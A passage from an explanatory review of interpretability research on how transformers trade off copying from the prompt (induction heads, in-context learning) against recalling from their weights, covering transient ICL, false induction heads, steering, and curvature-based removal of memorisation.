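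Networks learned both to use the prompt and to recall from their weights when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the *x*-th most common character proportional to *x*^−α. With α = 1, which is roughly the pattern of words in many languages, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one. The network then memorised the common characters and used the prompt for new ones. A higher α weakened in-context learning (ICL), and at α = 0, where all characters are equally common, the network showed only ICL.

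Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the same 12-layer transformer for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty prompts, so that copying was always enough to solve the task. ICL accuracy rose to a peak and then gradually fell, while recall slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that the network was losing an ability. As with the image classifiers trained on wrong labels, the general ability appeared before memorisation, which is the reverse of the order in grokking.

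Deeper networks lost ICL at about the same rate. ICL faded more slowly when there were more characters, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the loss for the length of the runs. With that penalty, recall faded instead. In terms of the efficiency theory from the work on modular addition, copying a label from the prompt seems to need less weight than storing thousands of labels. The penalty also worked when it applied only to the MLPs or only to the layers that process the images, but not when it applied only to the attention layers. This fits the idea that recall was displacing ICL, since earlier research had located stored facts mainly in MLPs.

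Wider networks also lost ICL more slowly. To test whether extra width simply made networks better at ICL, Singh and colleagues trained other networks on data that only ICL or only recall could solve. Width consistently helped recall but not ICL. They concluded that a wider residual stream probably reduces the competition between the two for space. None of these results show whether the networks still had the faded ability but relied on recall instead, or whether training had destroyed it.

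### How an induction head copies a label

To answer that, it helps to know the circuit that does the copying. An attention head computes three vectors at every position in the prompt: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and each comparison gives a score. It turns the scores into weights in the same way as a model turns logits into probabilities, and then copies a mixture of the values with those weights. If one of five positions scores 4 and the others 0, it gets a weight of

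*e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + 4) ≈ 0.93,

so the head copies almost entirely from there.

Suppose a prompt contains an image of character K, the label 24, an image of character M, the label 25, and another image of K. The correct continuation is 24. To predict it, an attention head at the last position would have to attend to the label 24, but the vector for that label contains no information about K. Two heads in successive layers can solve this together.

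1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies what is there. The position of the label 24 now also records that K came before it.
2. In the second layer, an induction head at the last position turns the image of K into a query. Its keys come from the records that the first layer made, so the best match is the position of the label 24.
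3. The induction head copies the label from that position, which raises the logit of 24.

The circuit does not depend on what K looks like or on which label it has, so it also works for characters and labels that the network has never seen together. (The heads that copied false answers in GPT-J are a kind of induction head.)

### One prompt, four tests

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the rise and fall of ICL in a network small enough to analyse part by part. The network had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs, and it learned 12,800 characters. Each prompt had two labelled images before the query, one of which always showed the query's character.

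They found that ICL was replaced by a strategy they call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which the network gave the label it had learned for a character only if that label was somewhere in the prompt. When the label was missing, accuracy stayed at about 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing, even after a run sixteen times as long as the main one.

Four tests distinguish the strategies. Suppose the characters K, M and R have the labels 24, 25 and 61 in training, and K₁ and K₂ are two drawings of K. The table gives the answer each strategy would produce.

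| Prompt type | Prompt | Copying (ICL) | Recall among the labels shown (CIWL) | Pure recall (IWL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | K₁ 24, M₁ 25, K₂ | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ICL test | K₁ 0, M₁ 1, K₂ | 0 | 0 or 1 | 24 |
| IWL test | M₁ 25, R₁ 61, K₂ | 25 or 61 | 25 or 61 | 24 |
| CIWL test | M₁ 24, R₁ 61, K₂ | 24 or 61 | 24 | 24 |
| Flip test | K₁ 25, M₁ 24, K₂ | 25 | 24 | 24 |

The correct answer is 0 in the ICL test and 24 in the IWL and CIWL tests. The Flip test swaps the two trained labels and counts 25 as correct, so a network that always copies scores 100% and one that always uses CIWL scores 0%. In every test except IWL, Singh and colleagues compared only the logits of the two labels in the prompt, so chance is 50%.

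The Flip test is useful while a network has both strategies, because it is the only one of the four where copying and CIWL give opposite answers. Suppose that copying adds a certain amount to the logit of the label beside the matching image, and that CIWL adds another amount to the logit of the trained label. The correct answer then has these probabilities:

| Copying adds | CIWL adds | ICL test | CIWL test | Flip test |
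|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In the third row, the network can still copy, but this ability is masked whenever the trained label is also available. In the bottom row, the network has lost the ability. The Flip test alone cannot separate these cases because the network gives the wrong answer in both. The ICL test can, because its prompts contain no trained label for CIWL to use.

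In the real network, ICL dominated at first. The two strategies then coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts, while accuracy on the Flip test fell below 50%. By the end, the network scored 98.7% on the CIWL test and about zero on the Flip test, and it no longer showed ICL on the ICL test either. This pattern resembles the bottom row, so recall was no longer just overriding a working copying circuit.

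### Swapping layers between snapshots

CIWL uses attention heads in the second layer. At the query's position, these heads attend to the label that the network learned to associate with the character during training, regardless of which image that label follows in the prompt, and copy it to the output. A one-layer network can learn to do this, but in the two-layer network these heads relied heavily on the first layer. Removing the first layer's contribution to their keys lowered accuracy on the CIWL test from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its contribution to their values lowered it to 59.3%. An induction head depends on the first layer in a similar way, so Singh and colleagues suspected that the two strategies shared parts.

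They tested this by combining layers from different snapshots of the same training run. In one experiment, they joined the second layer from the end of training, when the network relied on CIWL, to first layers from earlier snapshots. For snapshots taken after the initial learning phase, the combined network behaved almost exactly as the original had at that snapshot. For example, with a first layer from the ICL period, the final second layer copied labels from the prompt. In the other experiment, they joined the first layer from one snapshot to second layers from later ones. The combined network's behaviour hardly changed across those later snapshots, even though the original network went on to switch strategies.

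The first layer therefore determines which strategy the network uses. During the ICL period, first-layer heads at a label's position attended to the image just before it, as the induction circuit requires. Later they attended to the label itself, so the network lost the record of which image came before it. The second-layer heads still found a match and copied a label, but they now matched on the label's own identity.

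So training had partly dismantled the induction circuit behind ICL. The second-layer heads still worked, as part of CIWL, but the first-layer heads had taken on a new function. Removing CIWL from the finished network therefore may not restore ICL. Deleting the second-layer heads would remove a component that both strategies need, and blocking CIWL in some other way would not turn the first-layer heads back into previous-token heads. This conclusion is inferred from the swaps, not from such an ablation. Putting back an earlier first layer does restore ICL, because it supplies the missing half of the circuit.

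The loss may not always be permanent. When Singh and colleagues added MLPs to the network and used only five drawings of each character, ICL faded and later returned.

### Why ICL appears before it fades

CIWL eventually replaces ICL, but Singh and colleagues found that the second layer, which the two share, helps ICL to form in the first place. When they gave characters new random labels in every prompt, so that only ICL could work, a network trained from scratch made little progress for a long time. A network that started with the second layer of a fully trained CIWL network, and kept that layer fixed, learned quickly.

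That second layer might have been useful only because its network had gone through an ICL period. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained another network on prompts that CIWL could solve and ICL could not, and took its second layer from different points in training. The layer helped ICL form only when they took it between about 10 million and 32 million prompts into training. The two strategies therefore cooperate for a while and then compete, which they call "coopetition".

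They captured this in a small mathematical model. If single numbers replace its vectors and every target value is 1, the loss is

[(1 − *abc*)² + μ] · (1 − *dbc*)² + α(*ad*)².

Here *a* stands for the first-layer part of ICL, *d* for the first-layer part of CIWL, and *b* and *c* for the second-layer parts that they share. The number μ is an error that ICL cannot remove, and α is the cost of using the first layer for both strategies. (This α is unrelated to the one for skew.) With *b* = *c* = 1 and μ = α = 0.1, the loss is:

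| | *d* = 0 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| *a* = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Learning ICL removes most of the loss, but the loss reaches zero only with CIWL and no ICL. In the full model, *d* has 160 entries and *a* has 20, so *d* takes longer to learn. In the simulation, ICL therefore appeared first and disappeared as CIWL formed.

If μ were zero, ICL alone would also reach zero loss, so abandoning it would bring no improvement. Singh and colleagues reasoned that μ reflects the difficulty of matching two different drawings of the same character, whereas CIWL matches a drawing to a label that never varies. They therefore trained networks on prompts in which the matching image was identical to the query. ICL then persisted in both the two-layer network and 12-layer networks. The prediction came from a very simplified model, so its success is good evidence for this explanation of why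 ICL fades.

### A network in which recall was masked

The two mechanisms do not always share parts. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Each prompt consisted of four pairs of symbols followed by the first symbol of a pair, and the network had to give that symbol's partner. Sixteen common symbols had regular partners that the network could memorise. The 64 rare symbols kept getting new random embeddings, so the network could find their partners only in the prompt. During training, each symbol was rare with probability 0.9.

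Musat and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data and the architecture, gradient descent can change such a network only along a small set of interpretable directions in its weights. This network has 28 of them, and only four grew appreciably in training:

- α makes the first head attend to the previous symbol.
- β makes the second head compare the query with the symbols that the first head copied.
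- γ makes the output give the symbol that the second head found.
- δ makes the output give the query's memorised partner directly.

Together, α, β and γ form an induction head, while δ only performs recall. To check these roles, Musat and colleagues removed all but a chosen set of directions from the trained weights. They measured ICL on prompts with only rare symbols, and IWL on prompts that had only common symbols and lacked the correct pair.

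| Directions kept | ICL accuracy | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| α, β, γ, δ | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| α, β, γ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| δ | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| α, β | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| α, γ | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| β, γ | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The complete network recalled the right partner only 22% of the time, but with δ alone it did so 99% of the time. Removing the weights outside the four main directions did not improve recall, so the induction head must have been interfering with it, presumably by copying an irrelevant symbol from the prompt. Here the general mechanism masked recall, the reverse of what happens in networks that memorise sums, so a search for masked capabilities should allow for both cases.

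The figure of 0.99 needs some caution because the experimenters used their knowledge of the task to write the direction δ as a complete table of correct partners. The network contributes only a single number, the strength of δ. Once everything else is removed, almost any positive strength makes the right partner's logit the highest, even if the network has learned only some of the pairs. The results table also has no random direction as a control, though its last three rows show that cutting the network down does not by itself produce recall. The growth of δ during training is better evidence that the network learned the pairs, since δ is unlikely to have grown so much otherwise. It reached its final level well before the induction head formed.

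Recall and in-context learning were easier to separate in Musat and colleagues' network, where recall bypasses the attention heads, than in the network of Singh and colleagues (2025), where recall used attention to find a label in the prompt. It also helped that Musat and colleagues made the heads write to separate, perpendicular parts of the residual stream. In an ordinary language model, the parts that heads write to may overlap.

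Even separate circuits compete during training. Once recall answers a question correctly, that question has almost no error left and does little to strengthen the induction head. If *f_r* is the share of queries that are rare, and *f_v* is the share of common queries whose partner in the prompt is not the usual one, then fully developed recall multiplies the training signal for ICL by about

*f_r* + (1 − *f_r*)*f_v*.

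If 10% of queries are rare and 20% of the common ones have an unusual partner, the signal for ICL is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of what it would be without recall. Musat and colleagues also prove that, in long prompts, the signal grows in proportion to the number of times the relevant pair appears. Both results help explain why Chan and colleagues found more ICL with rare characters, changing labels and bursty prompts.

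### Words the network has never seen

ICL can also become less general without disappearing. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) studies what it calls structural ICL, which still works when random numbers replace a word's embedding. Similarly, a reader can tell from "the gluck is wug" that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective, although neither word means anything.

They looked for this ability in the MultiBERTs, a set of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. They trained probes on ordinary text to tell nouns from adjectives, then applied them to short sentences in which random embeddings replaced the noun and the adjective. Accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. They also used sentences such as "the happy is dog", in which a word's position conflicts with its usual class, much as the prompt conflicts with memory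 in the Flip test. Over training, the probes' predictions came to depend less on position and more on the word's usual class.

A probe trained on ordinary words may rely on their memorised classes. It could then fail on random embeddings even if the model still represented the role of those embeddings in the sentence. Anand and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers on an artificial version of the task and scored the transformers' own answers. Accuracy on random embeddings again peaked early and then fell to zero, though in most cases the transformers could still use context for familiar words.

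A more likely explanation for this than masking is that the mechanism for using context had come to depend on information in the trained embeddings. Masking is a poor explanation because a random embedding has no memorised class that could override the context. Average scores can hide the problem. When some words were far more common than others (α = 1.5), the network scored well overall by memorising the common words but failed completely on the rare ones.

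Anand and colleagues prevented this loss by resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps, so that the network could never rely on memorised classes for long. Structural ICL then persisted, but recall did not develop. When they reset the embeddings only in the earlier part of training, the network used recall for common words and context for rare and new ones. A penalty on large weights, which had preserved ICL in Singh and colleagues (2023), did not preserve structural ICL.

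They also tried a version of this on GPT-2 large, a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on text from Wikipedia, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings and restoring the original embeddings after every step. The model became much better at simple syllogisms about things with unfamiliar names, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same text did not produce this improvement. The comparison shows that the random embeddings mattered, but the fine-tuning may have taught GPT-2 to handle new names rather than revealed a hidden ability to do so.

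### A lost response that a probe can still read

Further training can also suppress a network's use of some evidence in the prompt while leaving that evidence readable inside the network. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, trained small transformers on series of positions from 1 to 16, each labelled 0 or 1. In most series, the labels changed from 0 to 1 at some threshold. In a quarter of the series, they changed back to 0 at a higher position, so the 1s formed an interval. The series included some random noise, and the network had to infer from the examples which kind of rule applied.

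Li and colleagues then trained the networks for another 20,000 steps without any interval series. The networks became much slower to recognise an interval. They behaved as if the probability of meeting one had dropped from 0.25 to about 10^−7.4, and they were no slower than an ideal statistical reasoner with that expectation would be. The networks therefore needed far more evidence before they changed their predictions, but a memorised answer was not overriding that evidence.

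A linear probe on the residual stream could still estimate how strongly the examples favoured an interval. It explained 84% of the variation in the correct value, compared with 90% in networks that had continued training on the original mixture. When Li and colleagues put the interval series back, the old behaviour returned within 200 to 600 steps, which also suggests that much of the mechanism had survived.

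They then tried to bring the response back by steering. Pushing the activations along the probe's own direction had no effect. A simple example shows how a probe can read a signal along a direction that is almost useless for changing it. Suppose that a network has two activations,

*x*₁ = *s* + 20*n* and *x*₂ = *n*,

where *s* is the signal and *n* is something irrelevant. A probe can recover *s* exactly by computing *x*₁ − 20*x*₂, so its direction is (1, −20). But when *s* changes, only *x*₁ changes, so the direction in which the network encodes *s* is (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between the two directions is about 0.05, which means that they are nearly perpendicular. A push along the probe's direction mostly changes *x*₂, which carries no signal. In the trained networks the corresponding cosines were 0.03 to 0.06.

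Pushing along the encoding direction partly worked. In networks whose further training had used the same objective as before, the strongest push cut the average delay in recognising an interval from 6.4 steps to 3.1. In networks whose further training had also used a different objective, it cut the delay from 5.6 steps to 3.8, while an equally large random push left it at 5.6. However, no direction met the criterion Li and colleagues had set in advance, that a small push should change the timing by at least one step. The strong pushes also made the networks detect intervals in series that had only a threshold. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be a general bias towards intervals, much as the retrained skin-lesion classifier had mostly become more likely to answer "malignant".

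## Language models given false examples

The prompt can also conflict with what a language model learned from ordinary text. Many models can sort film reviews into positive and negative without examples. But if the prompt contains a series of wrongly labelled reviews, the model tends to mislabel the next one too. Halawi and colleagues asked whether the model still works out the right answer internally before it follows the examples and gives a wrong one.

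Halawi and colleagues used 14 text classification datasets: three on sentiment, four on hate speech, two on whether two texts are paraphrases, two on whether one statement follows from another, and three on topic. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a text for the model to label. In one version, all the labels were correct. In the permuted version, they shifted every label by one class, so that sports articles were labelled "business", business articles were labelled "science", and so on. The errors were consistent, so the model could learn them as a rule.

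Models often favour one label regardless of the text. To allow for this on two-class tasks, Halawi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median across the dataset. For example, if "positive" had a median probability of 0.7, a positive review for which the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.6 counted as wrong.

With 40 examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were permuted than when they were correct. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 with half the labels permuted. On tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the permuted label about twice as often after 40 false examples as with none, so it was imitating the errors rather than just answering at random.

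### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's answer after each layer. With correct examples, accuracy tended to rise with depth. With permuted labels, accuracy was about the same as with correct examples in the early layers, then fell. They call the point where the two accuracies diverge the critical layer, and locate it where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, the gap reached that size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets they examined, although the tasks were very different.

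A model is "overthinking" when an intermediate layer gives better answers than the last one. When the labels in the prompt's examples were permuted, GPT-J's answers read out after layer 16 were more accurate than its final answers on all but one dataset. Ten other models also overthought, including three instruction-tuned models.

In one check, they replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" in a dataset of film reviews with "A" and "B", and the early layers no longer beat chance when the examples were false. This makes sense if the early answer comes from an association the model learned in training between good reviews and the word "positive", since it has no such association with the letter "A".

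Ten of 15 wordings of the film-review prompt produced the rise and fall in accuracy, four did not, and the remaining one gave poor accuracy throughout. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when the examples were correct, so some of the benefit of stopping early is unrelated to false examples.

### Removing the late attention heads

Halawi and colleagues set parts of the late layers to zero to find which components cause the fall in accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over the 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points for each figure.

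| Model | Examples | Full model | Without late heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | false | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.5% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | false | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT2-XL | correct | 54.2% | 54.1% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | false | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.7% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.2% |

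Removing GPT-J's late attention heads raised its accuracy under false labels by 10 points and lowered its accuracy under correct labels by only 1. Removing the late MLPs had almost no effect, so the gain did not come from disabling just any part of the late layers. But the accuracy gap between false and correct examples only shrank from 28 points to 17. The ablation shows that GPT-J could have answered better than it did, but not that it had computed the full answer to every question.

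In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, none of the three removals changed accuracy under false labels by more than the standard error, although the logit lens showed overthinking in this model on most datasets. Someone who had tried only the ablation, and only on this model, would have had little reason to suspect that a better answer was present.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for the particular heads that copy false labels. They gave each head a score for how much it attended to the labels of examples in the same class as the new text:

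score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of classes − 1)

Suppose there are three classes, and a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of same-class examples and a total of 0.2 on the labels of examples from the other two classes. Its score is 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that attends equally to every label scores 0 if the three classes are equally common.

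The high-scoring heads are called false induction heads. They match the current text to an earlier text of the same class, rather than matching the current token to an earlier copy of itself as ordinary induction heads do. On average, the five with the highest scores raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

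Removing the five selected heads closed 38.9% of GPT-J's accuracy gap, roughly as much as removing every late head did, and lowered accuracy under correct labels by only 1.3 points. The benefit was much less consistent when only half of the examples had permuted labels. The next table shows the percentage of the gap that each removal closed in that setting, where a negative number means the gap widened.

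| Dataset | Task | Five selected heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem Sentiment | sentiment | 66.4 | 17.4 |
| AGNews | topic | 46.6 | 9.1 |
| MRPC | paraphrase | 7.7 | −38.5 |
| Ethos | hate speech | −5.2 | 7.3 |
| SICK | whether a statement follows | −19.7 | −11.0 |
| Average of all 14 | | 15.1 | −16.5 |

Removing the selected heads did not help on Ethos or SICK. Single rows can be unreliable because dividing by a small gap produces large percentages. With random labels on MRPC, for example, removing the selected heads closed 116% of the gap, and removing random heads closed 47%. The averages are more reliable. On average, removing the selected heads helped more than removing random ones, but this doesn't establish a masked answer on any particular dataset.

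Later work on other models suggests why removing five heads has a limited effect. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using prompts in which, for example, "foo" followed pleasant sentences and "bar" followed unpleasant ones. About 20 heads in the middle layers record each sentence's class at the position of its label. About 90 heads in the upper layers then compare the new sentence's class with these records and copy the matching label. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer's logit, so a lead of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. If GPT-J copies labels in a similar way, removing five heads would leave most of the copying intact.

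Gao and Gao replaced each head's output with its average instead of zero, and used random heads as a control. They also tried labels that were real words for the two classes. With these labels, the same kinds of heads carried the part of the model's preference that followed the examples, but the part that followed the words' meaning came from outside the circuit. This supports the idea that the prompt masks a separate pathway, since a model could lose the copying heads and still connect a good review with the word "positive".

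### A stored fact against a statement in the prompt

A single false statement can have the same effect as a series of false examples. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can either copy "Google" from the prompt or recall the true answer, "Apple". GPT-2 small gave the false word a higher probability than the true one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

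Two of the model's attention heads worked against the copying. Both attended to the false word and lowered its logit, but they did little to raise the logit of the true word. When Ortu and colleagues removed these two heads, the share of prompts on which the true word won fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. The heads help by suppressing the false word rather than by storing facts.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention of these two heads to the false word by 5. The model now gave the factual answer in 50% of cases. In Pythia 6.9B, a larger model, the same change to three heads raised the figure from 30% to 50%. The researchers had tried four multipliers and kept the one that produced the most factual answers, so the exact figures are somewhat inflated.

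Suppressing a copied word enough makes the model output the word with the next-highest logit. Suppose "Google" has a logit of 15, the correct answer "Apple" has 14, and "Microsoft" has 12. Lowering "Google" by 2 makes "Apple" the answer. Because the intervention did not favour "Apple" over "Microsoft", the lead of "Apple" must come from elsewhere in the model. This is better evidence of stored knowledge than if the intervention had raised the logit of "Apple" directly. If "Microsoft" had been in second place, the same intervention would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

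However, the lead may not come from memory. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments and found that many prompts revealed the fact. The two largest categories, vehicles and computers, made up over half of the GPT-2 prompts. Most of these were about which company made a product, and the product's name often began with the company's, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". When the two heads were amplified, the fact beat the false word more than half the time in only three categories, including these two. In the others, which covered facts such as a celebrity's nationality, GPT-2 still mostly copied the false word.

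Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that GPT-2 could complete without the false statement, but Dotsinski and colleagues also found that the model's top answer was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000. They therefore built a new set of 6,098 prompts whose facts GPT-2 did complete correctly. On these, amplifying the two heads raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%, so the main result still held.

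Changing the wording of the prompt worked about as well as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues ended the prompt with a question, "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the true answer 49.8% of the time. Copying had apparently been strong partly because the original prompt repeated the false sentence almost word for word. Combining the question with the amplified heads raised the reported share of true answers to 94%, but this figure excludes answers that were neither the true word nor the false one. Those made up 1,403 of the 4,329 answers, so GPT-2 actually gave the true word about 64% of the time. Comparing only two candidate answers can make suppression of the false word look more like recall of the fact than it is.

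Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of attention heads that controlled the outcome in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Their interventions raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%, even though they had selected prompts for which the model knew the fact. The copying may be spread over many heads, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones. Either way, the small effect is weak evidence of what Llama knows.

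### Heads that also do useful work

Users sometimes want a model to follow unusual examples, though Halawi and colleagues treated the copied label as the wrong answer. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. The examples imply a rule of adding one to the true sum, so the expected answer is 7. All six models they tested learned to do this from the prompt, and improved with more examples.

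In Gemma-2 9B, they traced the extra +1 to a circuit built much like an induction head. At each example's answer, some heads record that the answer differs from the ordinary sum. Six later heads retrieve this information at the new sum, and each contributes part of the shift in the model's answer. For example, one raises the logit of the next number up, and another raises the logits of all digits greater than the ordinary answer.

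Ye and colleagues ran Gemma on the unusual sums but replaced the outputs of the six heads with their outputs on a prompt of ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, while the share of answers that were correct by ordinary addition rose to 100%. Replacing six random heads changed little. Since the replacement outputs came from a prompt with correct examples, they may have pushed the model towards 6 as well as removing the push towards 7. But the result fits the rest of the analysis, in which the model first adds normally and later heads change the answer.

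If 6 is the right answer, this operation appears to unmask the ability to add almost perfectly, but if 7 is right, it has destroyed the ability to learn a new rule from examples.

Replacing the outputs of the six heads also substantially reduced accuracy on two other tasks. One was a simple cipher in which each letter stands for the letter two places later in the alphabet. The other was addition in base 8, where 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41. Gemma had little skill at base 8 addition to begin with, because it seemed to add in base 10 and sometimes adjust the result. It got 93 of 100 sums right when no adjustment was needed, but only 16 of 100 when both digits had to change. The cipher is therefore the better example of a useful ability that depends on these heads.

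Ye and colleagues warn that removing false induction heads to make a model more truthful could also remove useful abilities. They did not test this on the five heads in GPT-J. Halawi and colleagues had checked for side effects by measuring accuracy with correct examples, but that check can easily miss this kind of damage because the model can often get the answer from its weights without copying. A better check would use invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings the model can only learn from the prompt. The heads that copy labels in Gao and Gao's models are needed for such prompts.

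### Less copying without more recall

Stopping a model from copying a false statement in its prompt does not always bring back the correct answer it knows. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tested this on three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They used only questions that a model answered correctly from memory but wrongly when the prompt contained a convincing false statement, so they knew in advance that there was a correct answer to recover.

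They built a steering vector from thousands of pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair stated a false answer to a question, such as that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas (it is in Antarctica). The other sentence in that pair mentioned the Americas in an unrelated statement about seeds. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of sentence gave a direction for treating a statement as irrelevant. Adding this vector should reduce copying, and subtracting it should encourage copying. The vector averages over 27 kinds of fact, so it is unlikely to contain the answer to any particular question.

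Adding the vector at the position of the false answer, at a strength of 30, made the models recall facts again. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the share of true answers rose from near zero to a peak of 66% in Gemma2-2B, about 74% in T5Gemma-2B and 25% in OLMo-2 1B. This is good evidence of masked knowledge, because the models had to produce the specific answers themselves.

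When Farahani and colleagues added the vector at the question's subject or at the last token instead, copying fell sharply but the true answers did not return. They suggest that by the last token the model is already treating the false statement as true. They had chosen questions whose answers the model had learned, so anyone who suppressed copying only at one of these positions might have wrongly concluded that it hadn't learned them.

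Inducing copying was easier than restoring recall. It needed a strength of only 3, worked at all three positions and hardly affected fluency, whereas restoring recall made the text noticeably less fluent. The peak success rates do not show the same advantage. On PopQA, induced copying reached only 34% in Gemma2-2B, about half the rate for restored recall. The prompts told the models to copy an answer from the text whenever one was present, which may have made copying easier to induce and harder to stop.

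At a strength of 100, the generated text collapsed, but its scores for matching the wanted answer were often high. An evaluator who recorded only those scores might have chosen this setting as the most successful.

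## Removing memorisation from a language model's weights

Text that a model memorised in training stays in its weights, unlike a false statement in a prompt, which a user can delete. According to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, the language model Llama 3.1 70B can write out nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel when given only the start of its first chapter heading. If such memories compete with general abilities, deleting them in bulk should make a model better at some tasks.

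Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorisation from the weights of an image classifier and a language model. They ranked the directions in each model's weight matrices by how much the model's loss on many examples depended on them, then deleted the directions that affected the loss least. In the image classifier, this uncovered correct answers that memorised labels had masked. In the language model, it left reasoning mostly intact but damaged arithmetic.

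### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Suppose that training has brought the loss to a minimum, and an experimenter moves the weights a small distance *t* in some direction. The loss rises by about

½κ*t*²,

where κ is the curvature in that direction. Memorised examples tend to have high curvature, because a memorised answer depends on precise weights and a small change can destroy it.

A memorised example's loss curves most sharply along the direction that stores its answer, but averaged over many examples, that direction is flatter than the ones the model uses for everything. This suggests deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature. Suppose one of 100 training examples is memorised. Along a direction that the model uses for everything, each example's loss has a curvature of 1, so the average is 1. Along the direction that stores the memorised answer, that example's loss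 has a curvature of 20 and the other 99 have none, so the average is only 20/100 = 0.2.

Later experiments support the claim about single examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how sharply the loss of image generators curves when the training images change slightly. Retraining a model without its ten most memorised images lowered both its curvature and its memorisation.

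In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier with 10% of its labels wrong, then deleted the sharpest directions in its weights for one image at a time. Afterwards, the classifier gave mislabelled images their true labels more often than their memorised ones. Even when the researchers deleted nine directions for an image, the classifier still reproduced 99.8% of the wrong labels in the training set. The sharpest directions for an image therefore seem to hold mainly the memory of that image, and removing them can let the classifier give the correct label.

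### Estimating curvature with K-FAC

A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. A full description of its curvature needs one number for every pair of weights, or 10¹² numbers. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two matrices of a million numbers each.

For a weight matrix *W*, let *a* be the vector of activations going in and *g* the gradient at its output, which records how the loss would respond to small changes there. K-FAC averages over many examples to get

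*A* = average of *aa*ᵀ and *G* = average of *gg*ᵀ.

*A* describes which input patterns are common and strong, and *G* describes which output patterns affect the loss most. K-FAC combines them as if the inputs and gradients were independent, so a direction has high curvature if it connects a common input pattern to an influential output pattern. The gradients use answers drawn from the model's own predictions, so this step needs no correct labels.

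The K-FAC approximation seems good enough for this purpose. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) used curvature for the opposite task, writing new facts into a model along flat directions to avoid disturbing its other abilities. In small image classifiers, where exact curvature could also be computed, K-FAC preserved the old abilities almost as well as exact curvature did.

### The edit and a small example

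Merullo and colleagues edit a matrix in five steps.

1. Run the model on a sample of its training data and compute *A* and *G*.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices, which are the directions that each matrix only stretches or shrinks. Let *G* have eigenvectors *u_i* with stretching factors (eigenvalues) λ_i, and *A* have eigenvectors *v_j* with eigenvalues μ_j.
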